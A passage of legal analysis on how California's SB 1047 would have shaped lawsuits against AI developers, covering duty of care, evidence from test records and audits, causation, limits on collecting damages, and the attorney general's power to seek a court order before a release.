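SB 1047 would have helped most with the question of duty, which it would have settled for suits by the attorney general. Private victims would still have needed to persuade a court that developers owed them a duty, but they could have cited the legislature's decision that developers should guard against misuse.

The bill's test records, annual audits and access to unredacted protocols would also have made carelessness easier to prove. A court could have weighed the quality of a protocol, so a vague promise would have counted against the company. The bill would have helped much less in proving causation, since the state would still have had to show that the model materially enabled the harm.

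SB 1047 also would not have enabled a $5 billion company to pay its victims $100 billion. At best, its joint liability rule might have let them collect from some of the company's affiliates. The attorney general's power to seek a court order before a disaster mattered more here, because a judge can stop a release whatever the company is worth. But that power would have helped only if the attorney general learned of the danger in time.
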